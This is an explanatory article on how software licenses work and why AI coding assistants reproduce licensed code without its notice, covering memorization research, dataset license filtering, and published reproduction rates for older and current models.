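# How AI coding assistants carry or strip usage restrictions from the code they reproduce

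## What do software licenses require of someone who copies code?

AI coding assistants use language models to complete, write or edit program code. The models learned from large amounts of public code, much of which comes with a license, meaning the copyright holder's permission to use the code on certain conditions. These conditions range from keeping the author's name with the code to publishing one's own source code in return. Assistants sometimes reproduce existing code, often without its license. How much that matters depends on what the license required and whether copyright protected that piece of code at all, questions that programmers who copy by hand have faced for decades.

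Copyright covers code from the moment somebody writes it, even if it is never registered or marked. Sharing software is therefore illegal by default, as the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) explains in *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026). A license allows sharing on the terms the owner chooses.

Code remains under copyright when it is put online. A programmer who publishes code on GitHub, the largest host of open-source software, accepts terms of service that let other users view the code and "fork" it, or copy it within the site. According to *No License*, part of a licensing guide that GitHub created, these terms don't give anyone permission to use, modify or share the code for whatever purpose they like. GitHub's *Licensing a repository* also says that without a license, no one else may reproduce, distribute or build on the work. Public code with no license is therefore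 the most tightly restricted kind, though many people assume it is the least restricted.

The leading United States case on ignored license conditions is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a volunteer project whose free software programmed the decoder chips in model trains. A competitor, Matthew Katzer's company, put parts of the project's files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the pointer to the license and the description of what had changed. The trial court thought this was at most a breach of contract, but the Federal Circuit disagreed. The license granted its rights "provided that" the user did certain things, so those things were conditions of the permission, and someone who copies outside the permission infringes copyright. The distinction matters because both sides admitted that contract damages for breaking the free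 software license might be impossible to calculate, whereas copyright law offers an injunction, a court order to stop.

### Permissive, copyleft and ethical-use licenses

Permissive licenses allow almost any use of the code. The best-known example, *The MIT License*, as published by the Open Source Initiative, lets anyone use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell the software. In return, they must include the copyright notice and the permission text in "all copies or substantial portions of the Software", though the license does not define "substantial". The rest of the license is a disclaimer of warranty.

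Copyleft licenses add a duty to share. Version 3 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License* (2007), or GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified program to license "the entire work, as a whole" under the GPL to everyone who receives a copy. Anyone who distributes the program in compiled form must also make the source code available, either free or for no more than the cost of supplying it. The distributor must also keep the existing notices, mark the changes with a date, and charge no fee for the license itself.

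The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is a milder copyleft license suited to libraries, which are collections of functions that other programs call. SPDX, a Linux Foundation project that standardizes license names, lists its text as *GNU Lesser General Public License v3.0 only*. A closed-source application may call an LGPL library without releasing its own source code. Its maker must still disclose that it uses the library, supply copies of the GPL and LGPL, let users swap in a modified version of the library, and allow the reverse engineering they need to debug that version. This exception covers an application that uses the library through its interface and is not "otherwise based on" it. On a plain reading, pasting the body of an LGPL function into an application takes the application outside the exception.

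A third family of licenses forbids specific uses of the software, such as surveillance or harming people. These ethical-use restrictions have a contested history. Copyleft licenses, by contrast, let people run the program for any purpose and set terms only for passing it on. Together, these two families make up the restrictive licenses.

### Where the notice sits

All of this depends on the next person knowing that the conditions exist. A license notice is the text that identifies who owns the code and on what terms, and the Linux Foundation's *SPDX License IDs* lists several places where programmers put it. The most common are these:

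- a comment at the top of a source file, usually called the file header;
- a file named LICENSE in the project's top directory;
- the project's entry with a package manager, the service from which other programmers install it (this is the package metadata);
- a description in the README file.

A single file may have a different license from the project as a whole, so the LICENSE file does not always show which terms apply to the copied code.

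A more recent form is the SPDX tag, a one-line comment such as `SPDX-License-Identifier: MIT` that both people and scanning software can read. SPDX's *Handling License Info* argues for putting a tag in each source file because someone who receives a single file may not know which license applies if the project states it only in a top-level file. However, someone who copies only a function from the middle of a file leaves out both the tag and the header. The tag also records the license but not the owner, so for MIT code it cannot replace the copyright notice that the license requires.

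### Two functions pasted into a closed product

React, Facebook's library for building web pages, includes a small file for comparing objects, *shallowEqual.js*. One version of the file contains an eleven-line function named `is`, five lines of which are comments. The function checks whether two values are the same. It exists because JavaScript's ordinary comparison gets two unusual cases wrong: it treats zero and negative zero as equal, and it treats the special value "not a number" as different from itself. The function tells the two zeros apart by dividing 1 by each and comparing the results. It detects "not a number" with the expression `x !== x`, which is true only for that value.

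The file's header names Facebook as the copyright holder and points to the MIT license. A company can therefore paste `is` into a product, sell the product and keep its source code secret. It has to include Facebook's copyright line and the MIT text, which companies usually put in a file of third-party notices. The header only refers to the MIT text, which is in a LICENSE file in the root directory of "this source tree". Once the function has moved to another product, that root directory holds some other license, or none, so the programmer has to get the text from the original project. Keeping the header still helps, and it is easier than reconstructing the notice later. The Firefox browser's source code includes a React file, Facebook's *react-test-renderer-shallow.production.min.js*, with its header in place. The later version, Meta's *shallowEqual.js*, names Meta Platforms as the copyright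 holder and imports `is` from a separate file.

The GPL example comes from a video game. Id Software's *q_math.c*, part of the source code of Quake III Arena, has a header that places it under the GPL, "either version 2 of the License" or any later one. One of its functions, `Q_rsqrt`, quickly estimates one divided by the square root of a number, a calculation that 3D graphics need constantly. Rose-Hulman's *Fast Inverse Square Root* reproduces the function and calls it a classic hack. The code takes the bits that store the number and treats them as if they were an integer. It shifts them one place to the right and subtracts the result from the constant `0x5f3759df`. Read as a decimal number again, the outcome *y* is already a fair guess, and for an input *x* one further step improves it:

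*y* → *y* (1.5 − 0.5 *x* *y*²)

A company that pastes `Q_rsqrt` into a closed product and sells copies faces much stricter requirements than if it had copied `is`. Under version 3 of the GPL, it must license the whole product under the GPL and offer the source code to everyone who receives a copy. At least on paper, this applies even if the function is only a few lines in a program of a million. To avoid this, the company can ask id Software for separate permission, which the GPL expressly allows, or replace the function with its own. It cannot ship the function with a credit to id Software and keep the rest closed. Breaking the terms ends the license automatically, but a first-time violator who fixes the problem within 30 days of the copyright holder's notice gets the license back permanently.

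### When the conditions apply

If the same company uses `Q_rsqrt` only in an internal tool, it has no obligations under the GPL. The license lets people make, run and change programs "without conditions" as long as they do not "convey" them, which means enabling others to make or receive copies. A company may even give the code to a contractor who works on it exclusively for that company. The older version 2 uses the term "distribute" instead. It is unclear where distribution begins in complicated business arrangements, and *The Gift that Keeps on Giving*, a peer-reviewed law article, is entirely about this question.

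Running a program on a server for other people to use over a network is not conveying either, because the users don't receive a copy. COSS's *Licencing FAQ*, from a Finnish open-source association, gives the same answer for most open-source licenses and names as an exception the GNU Affero GPL, which can require the operator of a network service to publish the source. The JavaScript in a web page, by contrast, runs in the visitor's browser, so the site sends a copy of it, including a function like `is`, to every visitor.

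The MIT License has no such exemption for private use. Read literally, its notice condition covers every copy, even one kept private, though the notice serves little purpose until someone else receives the code. Ethical-use restrictions, by contrast, govern use itself, so they can apply even if the program is never distributed.

### When copied code carries no obligation

A license can only set conditions on something that needs permission, and copyright does not cover everything in a program. US law excludes ideas, procedures, processes, systems and methods of operation, however they are written down. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.* (2014), the Federal Circuit traced this rule to an 1879 Supreme Court case about bookkeeping. Someone who wrote a book on a new accounting method could stop people from copying his explanation, but not from using the method. Anyone may therefore write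 a new software function that does what an existing one does.

Verbatim copying is harder to judge because copyright doesn't protect every part of a program. Courts exclude elements dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, along with material already in the public domain. If there is practically only one way to write something, the expression "merges" with the idea and loses protection. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals region that includes California, merger is a defense, so the person who copied has to raise it. The remaining code needs only minimal creativity to be protected.

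Shortness alone is not a safe harbor. Google's Android system contained a nine-line function, `rangeCheck`, identical to one in Oracle's Java. The engineer who had written it at Sun, the company that created Java, later worked for Google and contributed it a second time. Google pointed out that nine lines were a vanishing fraction of the 2.8 million in the Java packages. Oracle's expert testified that an Android device calls the function 2,600 times just while switching on. The jury found infringement, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict and rejected any minimum number of lines. Two details limit what the episode proves. Google had admitted the copying and argued only that the amount was trivial, so the appeal did not test whether nine such functional lines deserve protection. And by agreement between the parties, the judgment on those lines was for zero dollars. (The larger fight,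 over thousands of lines of Java declarations, went on until 2021, when the Supreme Court held that Google's use of them was fair use and left open whether copyright covered them.)

Some licenses set their own threshold for how much copied code triggers their requirements. The LGPL waives its notice requirements when a compiled program includes only small items from a library's header files (files that declare what the library offers), such as inline functions of ten lines or fewer. This exception applies only to header files in LGPL-licensed libraries.

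By these standards both pasted functions are doubtful cases. The comments in `is` cite the numbered steps of a published algorithm, so a good deal of its content comes from a technical standard, and another competent programmer would write something close to it. The trick in `Q_rsqrt` is a method, which copyright doesn't protect, and it has been in use since the 1970s according to Rose-Hulman. But id Software's version has its own variable names and a comment about "evil floating point bit level hacking", and efficiency doesn't require either. The copier would have a decent argument in both cases, but a company that distributes software usually finds it cheaper to comply with the license than to find out whether it has to. There is less doubt when more code is copied, and a whole file of several hundred lines will nearly always contain protected expression.

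### How a coding assistant comes to copy

Coding assistants range from tools that finish the line a programmer is typing to agents that carry out a whole task, opening files and searching the web as they go. Programmers who published code on GitHub have sued over two of them, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in the case, *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* (2026), describes language models trained on millions of GitHub projects. The programmers say Copilot learns statistical patterns from that code and produces the most likely continuation of what the user has typed. An assistant can put existing code into a user's project in two ways. First, the model can memorize a passage from its training data and repeat it exactly or nearly so, which researchers call regurgitation. The lawsuit concerns this kind of copying, in which the assistant has no source file open, so any notice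 it adds must also come from the model. Second, an agent can copy part of something it opens during a task, such as a project file, the source of an installed library or a web page with sample code. The notice may then be a few lines above the copied code, or in a LICENSE file that the agent has no reason to open.

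## Why do AI coding assistants repeat code without its license?

A language model writes code one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the tokens so far, and picks one of the likelier candidates:

P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

The model reproduces a function or a license notice when it is a likely continuation of the text in the model's context. It does not look up where the code came from. Because a function can be very likely at a point where its notice is very unlikely, the model can reproduce the function without the notice.

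### What makes a model memorize code

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, studied CodeParrot, a model that writes Python. Its developers had published the training data, about 5 million files, so the researchers could compare the model's output with it. They had the model generate 20,000 passages of up to 512 tokens from an empty prompt, then searched the training files for exact matches of at least six lines, a minimum that excluded trivial code such as `a = 1`. They found 40,125 different memorized snippets. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because an empty prompt makes a model more likely to reproduce training data, but the experiment helped identify causes.

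One cause is repetition in the training data. The more often a snippet occurred there, the more often CodeParrot produced it, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. Another cause is the size of the model, which for CodeParrot is 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A smaller version with 110 million, trained on the same files, produced 23,574 memorized snippets under the same conditions.

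Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, tested a wider range of model sizes. They collected Python files with at least five copies on GitHub and cut out random passages of 150 tokens. They gave the first 100 tokens of each to CodeGen, a code model from Salesforce, and kept 1,000 passages whose last 50 tokens it completed exactly. They then tested each model with only the 50 tokens before the ending. The CodeGen model with 350 million parameters completed 10.1% of the passages exactly, the one with 2 billion 30.3%, and the one with 16 billion 47.1%. Because they had chosen passages that a model could already complete, these percentages don't estimate how much of its training data a model retains. Extra training on the same code also seemed to increase memorisation, as a 16-billion-parameter version without the final round of Python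 training completed only 29.7%.

The models in both studies are small and old by now, but *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, still recommends removing duplicates as a partial defense against memorization.

Public code is highly repetitive. To build a training dataset, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories, or project folders, containing 51.8 billion files. Only about one in ten of those files was unique. Dataset builders remove most of the copies, but they usually compare whole files, so a function that hundreds of people have pasted into otherwise different files stays in the data, as does a license header. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest this is one reason removing duplicates barely helped in a parallel test on ordinary text, where the largest model completed 72.8% of the passages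 without deduplication and 71.8% with it.

### Models memorize license text too

Yang and colleagues sorted 381 of the memorized snippets by hand and found license or copyright text in 216 of them. This was the most common of their 14 categories, compared with 129 snippets containing lines that import libraries. Among the smaller model's 100 most confident outputs, every memorized passage was license information. Al-Kaswan and colleagues also report a higher memorization rate for license text than for ordinary code, but they had only 13 license samples, too few to rely on.

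With an empty prompt, a model tends to produce whatever appears at the top of a file, so Yang and colleagues tried other prompts. When they used the most frequent memorized snippet, a piece of license text, the count fell from 216 to 150 and the model produced more code. They also tried function definitions, which are closer to what programmers use as prompts, and license text appeared in 222 of 381 samples. The model finished the function first, then wrote a license and import statements, as if starting another file.

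CodeParrot had plenty of license text available, but apparently no firm link between a particular license and a particular function. The standard Apache-2.0 header is identical above a sorting routine and above a payment system, and a popular function may appear under a dozen different headers in a dozen projects, so the header and the function are little help in predicting each other. This explanation is inferred from how the models work. It fits the experiment's results, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

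### Where the notice gets lost

Code can be separated from its license notice before training, when a dataset builder splits a repository into individual files. Many projects state their license only in a LICENSE file. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes software that reads this file to decide whether the surrounding code may enter the dataset. A later filter keeps plain-text files only if their names contain "requirement" or match a short list that includes "readme" and "todo". LICENSE isn't on the list, so the pipeline probably discards the license file after checking it.

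The 2026 edition of Hugging Face's code dataset, *The Stack v3*, records the repository, exact version and any detected license for each file. It stores these records in separate fields from the code, so a developer who trains a model on the code field alone leaves them out.

Removing duplicates from training data can also discard the copy that had the license notice. For its training set, Hugging Face groups files that overlap by an estimated 70% or more and keeps one from each group, taken from the repository with the most stars (GitHub users' bookmarks). Two copies of a long file that differ only in their headers would normally be grouped together. If the more popular project had deleted the header containing the notice, the model would learn the version without it.

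Some builders of coding models delete copyright notices from their training data on purpose. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, found these notices at the top of more than 15% of code files and removed them as "highly repetitive and irrelevant to the coding tasks". They also thought the notices might make the model perform worse. Removing them is sensible engineering, since reciting "Copyright Intel Corporation" would waste the model's capacity, but the MIT License requires people to keep these notices. It isn't clear how common the practice is. The steps Hugging Face lists for the newest version of The Stack do not include it.

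Privacy protection may have a similar effect. Hugging Face runs software that finds personal names and email addresses in the training files and replaces them with placeholders. If the software treats the name in a copyright line like any other name, the model is trained on a notice that doesn't name the owner. Newer models trained on older data can also be affected. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, describes a model trained partly on StarCoderData, an earlier collection whose builders also removed names and email addresses.

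Training can also separate code from its license notice. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so builders join many files together and cut the result into pieces of that length. Huang and colleagues joined files in random order. Lozhkov and colleagues trained their models on pieces of about 4,000 tokens before moving to 16,000. At 4,000 tokens per piece, a 12,000-token file spans at least three pieces, and only one contains the header with the notice. The model learns the functions in the other pieces without seeing that notice. A piece can also contain the end of one file followed by the start of an unrelated one, so the notice nearest to the first file's code belongs to the second file. Longer pieces make both problems rarer.

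Even if a file keeps its license header through all this, an assistant that continues a programmer's text is unlikely to reproduce the header, because it comes before the code. Programmers usually ask for completions in the middle of a file, below any header their own project has, and the most likely continuation of a half-written function is the rest of that function. To include the license notice, the model would have to write it after the code, where notices rarely appear. CodeParrot did sometimes write a license there, but nothing connected that license to the function above it.

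An agent that creates a whole new file starts at the top, where a license notice would naturally go, but it still has to choose the right one.

### How copyleft code gets past license filters

Dataset builders can reduce the problem by training only on code with permissive licenses. A perfect filter would keep out GPL code, which has much stricter terms. But assistants could still reproduce MIT code without the notice its license requires.

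For the first version of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues accepted or rejected whole repositories. A repository passed if every license detected in it was permissive. They took the licenses for 26.4 million repositories from public activity records and ran license-detection software on the other 110.9 million. They found no license for more than 80% of the repositories.

The same file often appears in several repositories under different licenses. Kocetkov and colleagues kept a file if at least one of those repositories had a permissive license. This rule includes MIT code that someone has copied into a GPL project but, as the researchers acknowledge, also GPL code that someone has wrongly copied into an MIT project. For example, if a student uploads Quake's `q_math.c` in a hobby project and adds an MIT LICENSE file, the file qualifies as permissive even though its own header names the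 GPL.

The researchers also mistakenly classed the LGPL and two other milder copyleft licenses as permissive at first. They removed the code under those licenses after their experiments, and estimated that it had made up less than 0.5% of the Python data.

For The Stack v2, Lozhkov and colleagues switched to labeling individual files whenever the activity records named no license, which was the case for 96.93% of repositories. The software takes these labels from files with names such as LICENSE or README, not from the source files, and applies them to everything in the same folder and the folders below. On this description, it never reads the header of `q_math.c`, so the student's copy still passes.

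The second version also relaxed one rule. Lozhkov and colleagues excluded code that their software recognized as copyleft, partly because they were unsure how its authors felt about such use, but they admitted files for which the software found no license. The third version does the same. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a news report on the release, points out that the public has no right to reuse these unlicensed files. The rule also admits some copyleft code, because if someone copies a GPL project's source files without the LICENSE file, the filter classifies the copies as unlicensed.

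People often copied code without its license long before AI assistants existed. *Stack Overflow* (2017), a study of code that moves between apps and the programming forum of that name, started from 399 apps containing 79,222 files that closely resembled code under a different license. *CodeIPPrompt*, a project that tested code models for copied output, identifies restrictively licensed training data as the root cause. Model builders included some of that code deliberately, and some got in because real-world licensing is inconsistent.

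### An audit of six training datasets

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements in Large Language Model Training*, checked how much copyleft code the training datasets contained. They identified 53 language models trained on whole code files and obtained six of the datasets used to train them. They then downloaded up to 10,000 GitHub repositories per programming language, all under the GPL or the Affero GPL, and compared their files with those in the datasets using digital fingerprints, which match only if two files are identical. They also searched the opening comment of each dataset file for the names of these licenses.

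| Dataset | Code files | Identical to a file in a copyleft repository | Opening comment names a GPL-type license |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The Stack v1 | 262.7 million | 16.1 million (6.1%) | 2.07 million (0.8%) |
| RedPajama | 28.8 million | 1.6 million (5.5%) | 15,544 (0.05%) |
| The Pile | 18.0 million | 4.1 million (22.8%) | 0.82 million (4.6%) |
| CodeParrot | 18.7 million | 2.7 million (14.3%) | 2.84 million (15.2%) |
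| GitHub-Code | 115.1 million | 5.5 million (4.8%) | 7.55 million (6.6%) |
| CodeClippy | 71.1 million | 8.0 million (11.2%) | 2.82 million (4.0%) |

Katzy and colleagues found 38 million identical files among 514 million. Only The Stack v1 and RedPajama were described as containing only permissively licensed code.

An identical file shows overlap but not who copied from whom, and a GPL project may lawfully include MIT code, so the 38 million matches are not a count of violations. GitHub-Code had the lowest overlap of the six datasets even though it wasn't filtered for permissive licenses, so overlap is a poor measure of how well a filter works. The fingerprints also miss many copies, because changing a file's indentation or, as Katzy and colleagues note, deleting its license header is enough to prevent a match.

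The opening comments are better evidence. GPL-type licenses appear in them far less often in the two filtered datasets than in the other four, so filtering removes most openly labeled copyleft code. The Stack v1 still contained about 2 million files with a comment naming such a license. Some of these files may offer a choice of licenses, and a simple text search can produce false matches, but checking the files' own headers would have caught most of them. Katzy and colleagues found another 11 million opening comments across the six datasets that discouraged copying without naming one of these licenses, including notices marking the code as confidential.

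### What is known about commercial assistants

All these details come from open projects, because commercial developers publish far less. *RepoMark* (2025), which proposes a way to detect whether a model trained on a given repository, notes that model trainers rarely disclose their data sources. According to Kocetkov and colleagues, OpenAI collected 179 GB of Python from 54 million public GitHub repositories for Codex, the model that originally powered Copilot, but released neither the data nor its licensing information. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) therefore says it is not completely clear whether Codex trained on copyleft code. People inferred that it had because Copilot reproduced such code and the GPL's text had appeared many times in its training data.

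Some of these causes probably also apply to models trained on private data. License headers are at the top of files no matter who trains the model, and popular functions are just as repetitive in a private copy of GitHub as in a public one. Outsiders can't tell whether a given company deletes headers or filters by license, or how well it filters. They can only examine the output, and two examples from Copilot's early days became widely known.

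In July 2021, days after GitHub opened Copilot to its first testers, the programmer Armin Ronacher posted a recording of it writing Quake's `Q_rsqrt`, complete with the original comments. Copilot also added a license, but not the GPL, which covers id Software's file. The model probably memorized the function because it is famous and programmers have pasted it all over the web. License text is easy to memorize too, but the model likely learned it separately from the function, so it could reproduce both exactly and still pair them wrongly.

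In October 2022 Tim Davis, a computer scientist at Texas A&M University, reported that Copilot had produced large chunks of his code for working with sparse matrices (tables of numbers that are mostly zero). The code is under the LGPL, but Copilot included neither the license nor his name. He had turned on the setting meant to block suggestions matching public code. Alex Graveley, one of Copilot's creators, replied that the output was similar to Davis's code but different. If so, an exact-match search like the ones in these studies could have missed part of it. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the model learned the code from Davis's own repository or from a copy that had already lost its license.

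The Quake error is more dangerous for a careful programmer, who may read the license, believe it and ship the function in a closed-source product. Davis's code came with no license, so a user who didn't already know the code had no reason to suspect that anyone owned it.

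## How often do assistants reproduce existing code?

Published rates range from about one suggestion in 11,000 to two generated fragments in three, mainly because researchers measured different things. Some looked at programmers' everyday work, while others gave a model the opening of a known function and compared its completion with the original. They also set different thresholds for how much code had to match, searched different collections of public code, and counted different units, such as single suggestions, functions or batches of 50 attempts.

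### GitHub's count from everyday work

In an internal trial, nearly 300 GitHub employees used Copilot in their daily work and received 453,780 suggestions of Python code (GitHub, 2021). Software flagged any suggestion that shared a run of at least 60 "words" with Copilot's training data, counting every bracket and punctuation mark as a word. That is roughly six lines of code, since an average line has about ten words. Code the programmer had already typed counted toward the 60, so even a short suggestion could be flagged if it completed a passage from the training data.

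Only 473 suggestions passed the filter. Many were near-repeats, because Copilot often made almost the same suggestion again after the programmer typed another line. Removing these left 185. The engineer who ran the study then set aside 144 that were long repetitive sequences, standard lists such as the prime numbers, or the usual way of doing a common task. GitHub called the remaining 41 recitations, which is one in about 11,000 suggestions, or one for every ten weeks that a programmer used Copilot.

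GitHub was evaluating its own product, and one engineer decided in the last step which matches counted as quotations. But GitHub published the matches so that others could classify them differently, and it had the training data, which outside researchers lack.

A later GitHub figure is much higher, at about 1% for verbatim copying of more than 150 characters, according to *AI-Generated Code* (2026), an article from the OpenChain Project, a Linux Foundation project on license compliance. That is ten times the share that passed the 60-word filter and 110 times the share of recitations. The lower threshold probably explains part of the gap, since 150 characters may be only four or five lines. The 1% also seems to include boilerplate, which the 2021 study removed by hand.

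### Prompts taken from known code

Programmers sometimes ask for a function that closely resembles an existing one. Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, tested this case with 7,347 Java methods (functions) from 146 popular GitHub projects, nearly all under copyleft licenses. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo each method's first line and descriptive comment, and asked it five times to write the rest. They compared the answers with the original methods using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that measures the share of matching tokens from 0 to 1. After reading a sample, they judged that most pairs scoring above 0.7 looked suspicious.

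About 83% of the methods scored zero. For 1.48% of them, the average of the five answers was above 0.7, and for 3.35% at least one answer was. These are shares of methods, but each method in the 3.35% had between one and five answers above 0.7, so between 0.7% and 3.4% of all answers were above it. The results also depend on the threshold, since only 0.88% of the methods had at least one answer with a perfect score.

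The rates rose sharply when Colombo and colleagues included the rest of the class, the block of related code that a Java method belongs to, in the prompt. The average score was above 0.7 for 9.73% of the methods, and at least one answer scored above 0.7 for 19.50%. Some of this increase may not come from memory, since the surrounding code also shows which names and helper functions the missing method should use. Telling the model not to copy any known implementation made no significant difference, at least for the methods with the closest matches.

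*CodeIPPrompt* (2023) used a similar design on a larger scale. The researchers collected 4,075,553 repositories under 34 licenses and made about 179,000 prompts from the first lines and comments of functions in five programming languages. They tested ten models and counted a similarity score above 0.5 as potential plagiarism. They chose that threshold because it agreed well with the judgments of nine experienced programmers who each assessed 200 pairs of programs.

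The results look alarming: 61% for GPT-4, 64% for Copilot, 65% for ChatGPT and 75% for Codex. However, these are the chances of getting at least one match in 50 generations. Colombo and colleagues cite the study as if a single request had a more than 50% chance of returning copyleft code. For Copilot, if the 50 generations were independent, the chance *p* for each one would follow from

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.64, so *p* ≈ 0.02

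The rate is about 2%. The researchers generated ten answers per prompt and kept the highest score, so if each of the 50 draws was the best of ten, a single answer would match far less often. But they didn't compare the output with every licensed program, so they may have missed copies of other code.

### Larger indexes and looser matches

Oscar Goñi, a computer scientist at an Argentine university, studied how much the size of the search matters. OpenChain Project's *How big is the risk of using LLM-generated code* (2025) describes how he checked model output with SCANOSS, which looks for matches in a large index of open-source code. The scanner uses the Winnowing algorithm, which turns short overlapping runs of text into numbers and keeps some of them as a fingerprint. Two files that share a passage will share some of these numbers even if the rest of their code differs.

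Goñi's research used an index 35 times larger than the dataset in which *LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) had looked for matches too close to be independent work. In *LLM-generated code and open source license compliance*, a summary of a talk on Goñi's research, Benito Bethencourt calls the resulting similarity rates "significantly higher" but gives no figure. This suggests that studies with small indexes miss matches. It's unclear how many of the extra matches are copies, because a larger index also contains more ordinary code that a model could match by chance. Goñi treats the fingerprints as a first check before closer analysis.

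*Insights and Analysis of Open-source License Violation Risks in LLMs Generated Code* (2025), in the International Journal of Software and Informatics, reports the highest rates of reproduction. The researchers had nine models write Python from either a description of what the code should do or a function's first line, then searched for the source of every fragment longer than six lines. They found cloned open-source segments in 68.5% of the 43,130 fragments written from descriptions and 60.9% of the 65,900 written from first lines. Of the files written from descriptions, 92.7% had no license declaration.

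These percentages combine results from very different models. CodeParrot and the CodeGen models had the highest clone rates and GPT-3.5-Turbo the lowest. The percentages are also based on a broad definition of a clone. The same researchers examined 229 AI-generated files on GitHub and found cloned segments in 136, or 59%. Only 38 files, or 17%, had clones of the two closest types, where the code is identical except for formatting, comments and details such as variable names. The researchers saw a risk of license violation in 30 files.

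### Current models and agents

All the models in these studies are out of date, so their reproduction rates are best treated as historical. Several 2026 studies test newer models, and their results vary widely.

Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-SWE*, a benchmark from Meta, asked agents to build whole programs. For each of 186 tasks, a software engineer working with a language model wrote a specification based on an existing GitHub project. The agent received only the specification, an empty folder and no internet access, so it couldn't look up the original. The researchers then split the agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated how many of these runs also appeared in the original:

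overlap = runs also found in the original ÷ all runs in the agent's code

Twelve tokens is about one line of code, so a single match is weak evidence of copying. An overlap above 50% means that most of the twelve-token pieces in the agent's code also appear in the original.

| Model | Highest overlap on any task | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | 30 | 13 |
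| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 0 | 0 |

The other six models, from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Z.ai, had maximum overlaps between 11% and 32%. Claude Fable 5, from Anthropic, passed 50% on about one task in six. Newer models don't necessarily reproduce less, since Claude Opus 4.8 passed 50% on 24 tasks and the older Opus 4.6 on none. Copying didn't reliably produce a working program either. Fable 5 solved its high-overlap tasks at almost the same rate as its other tasks.

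A specification based on one existing project is an unusual request, though a company that wants its own version of an open-source library might write something similar. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon (2026), tested the same models on both deliberate extraction and more ordinary work. The extraction test gave each model the first 40% of a real code change and asked for the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 continued 19.2% of 407 passages nearly verbatim (a similarity of at least 0.9). The rate was 4.9% for Opus 4.8, 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 0.7% for Kimi K3. The GPT, GLM and Kimi models did about as well on code written after their training data ended, so their few matches are probably good guesses.

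Cuadron and Gupta also tested the models as agents that changed a project step by step in response to written requests. At a looser threshold of 0.8, between 1.8% and 5.2% of the steps nearly matched the original developers' change, depending on the model. Opus 5.5 completed 27 passages exactly in the extraction test, but when it handled the corresponding requests as an agent, its solutions contained only 20% of those lines on average. A model that has memorized a passage can therefore still write something different when it isn't given the opening.

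Refusals make extraction rates harder to interpret. Claude Opus 5 declined to reproduce source text in about a third of cases, and its 14.1% extraction rate covers only the rest. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a model can also refuse to regenerate widely mirrored files from a description. When a model refuses, a low rate may reflect a safeguard and be poor evidence of what the model has memorized.

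Other 2026 work is just as divided. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compared agents' successful solutions with human developers' changes and found no sign of verbatim copying. Experts had reworded the tasks. By contrast, *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, after finding that leading models reproduced its official solutions verbatim or nearly so.

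None of these studies measures how often current assistants reproduce existing code for working programmers, and nobody appears to have repeated GitHub's 2021 study with a modern agent.

### What a small rate means for a team

If 25 programmers each accept 20 suggestions a day, 20 days a month, the team accepts 10,000 suggestions a month. The expected number of matches is 10,000 times the match rate per suggestion. The table uses GitHub's figures.

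| What counts as a match | Rate per suggestion | Expected matches per month |
|---|---:|---:|
| More than 150 characters copied verbatim | 1% | 100 |
| At least 60 "words" shared with the training data | 0.104% | 10.4 |
| The same, without repeated suggestions | 0.041% | 4.1 |
| The same, without repeats or boilerplate | 0.009% | 0.9 |

The same team gets a hundred matches a month under one definition of a match and about 0.9 a month, or 11 a year, under the strictest. At the lower rate, if matches occurred independently, the chance of at least one in a given month would be 1 − *e*^(−0.9), or about 60%.

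GitHub measured the suggestions that programmers saw, while the example counts those they accepted, so the example assumes that people accept copied code as readily as other code. At one recitation for every ten weeks of use, the 25 programmers would see about 11 a month and accept roughly one. They would accept more if they preferred copied code, perhaps because it was complete and well tested. The calculation also works poorly for agents, which may write hundreds of lines in response to one request.

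### Are the matches just boilerplate?

Most matches may be code that many people would write anyway, which would make the number of matches weak evidence of copying. GitHub's results support this, since 144 of its 185 distinct matches (78%) were repetitive or standard code. One of Colombo and colleagues' examples of a perfect match is a method that counts bribes in a queue and prints "Too chaotic". Its comment begins "To solve this question", so it looks like an answer to a programming exercise, and people post such answers widely online.

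Human programmers also write similar code without copying, and *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) includes the kind of baseline for this that the older studies lack. It compares a machine-learning agent's code with 1,350 human solutions to 30 tasks. At every reported percentile, the agent's code overlapped less with the human solutions than those solutions overlapped with one another. None of the 924,750 agent-human pairs exceeded the cutoffs, which were set at the 95th percentile for human pairs.

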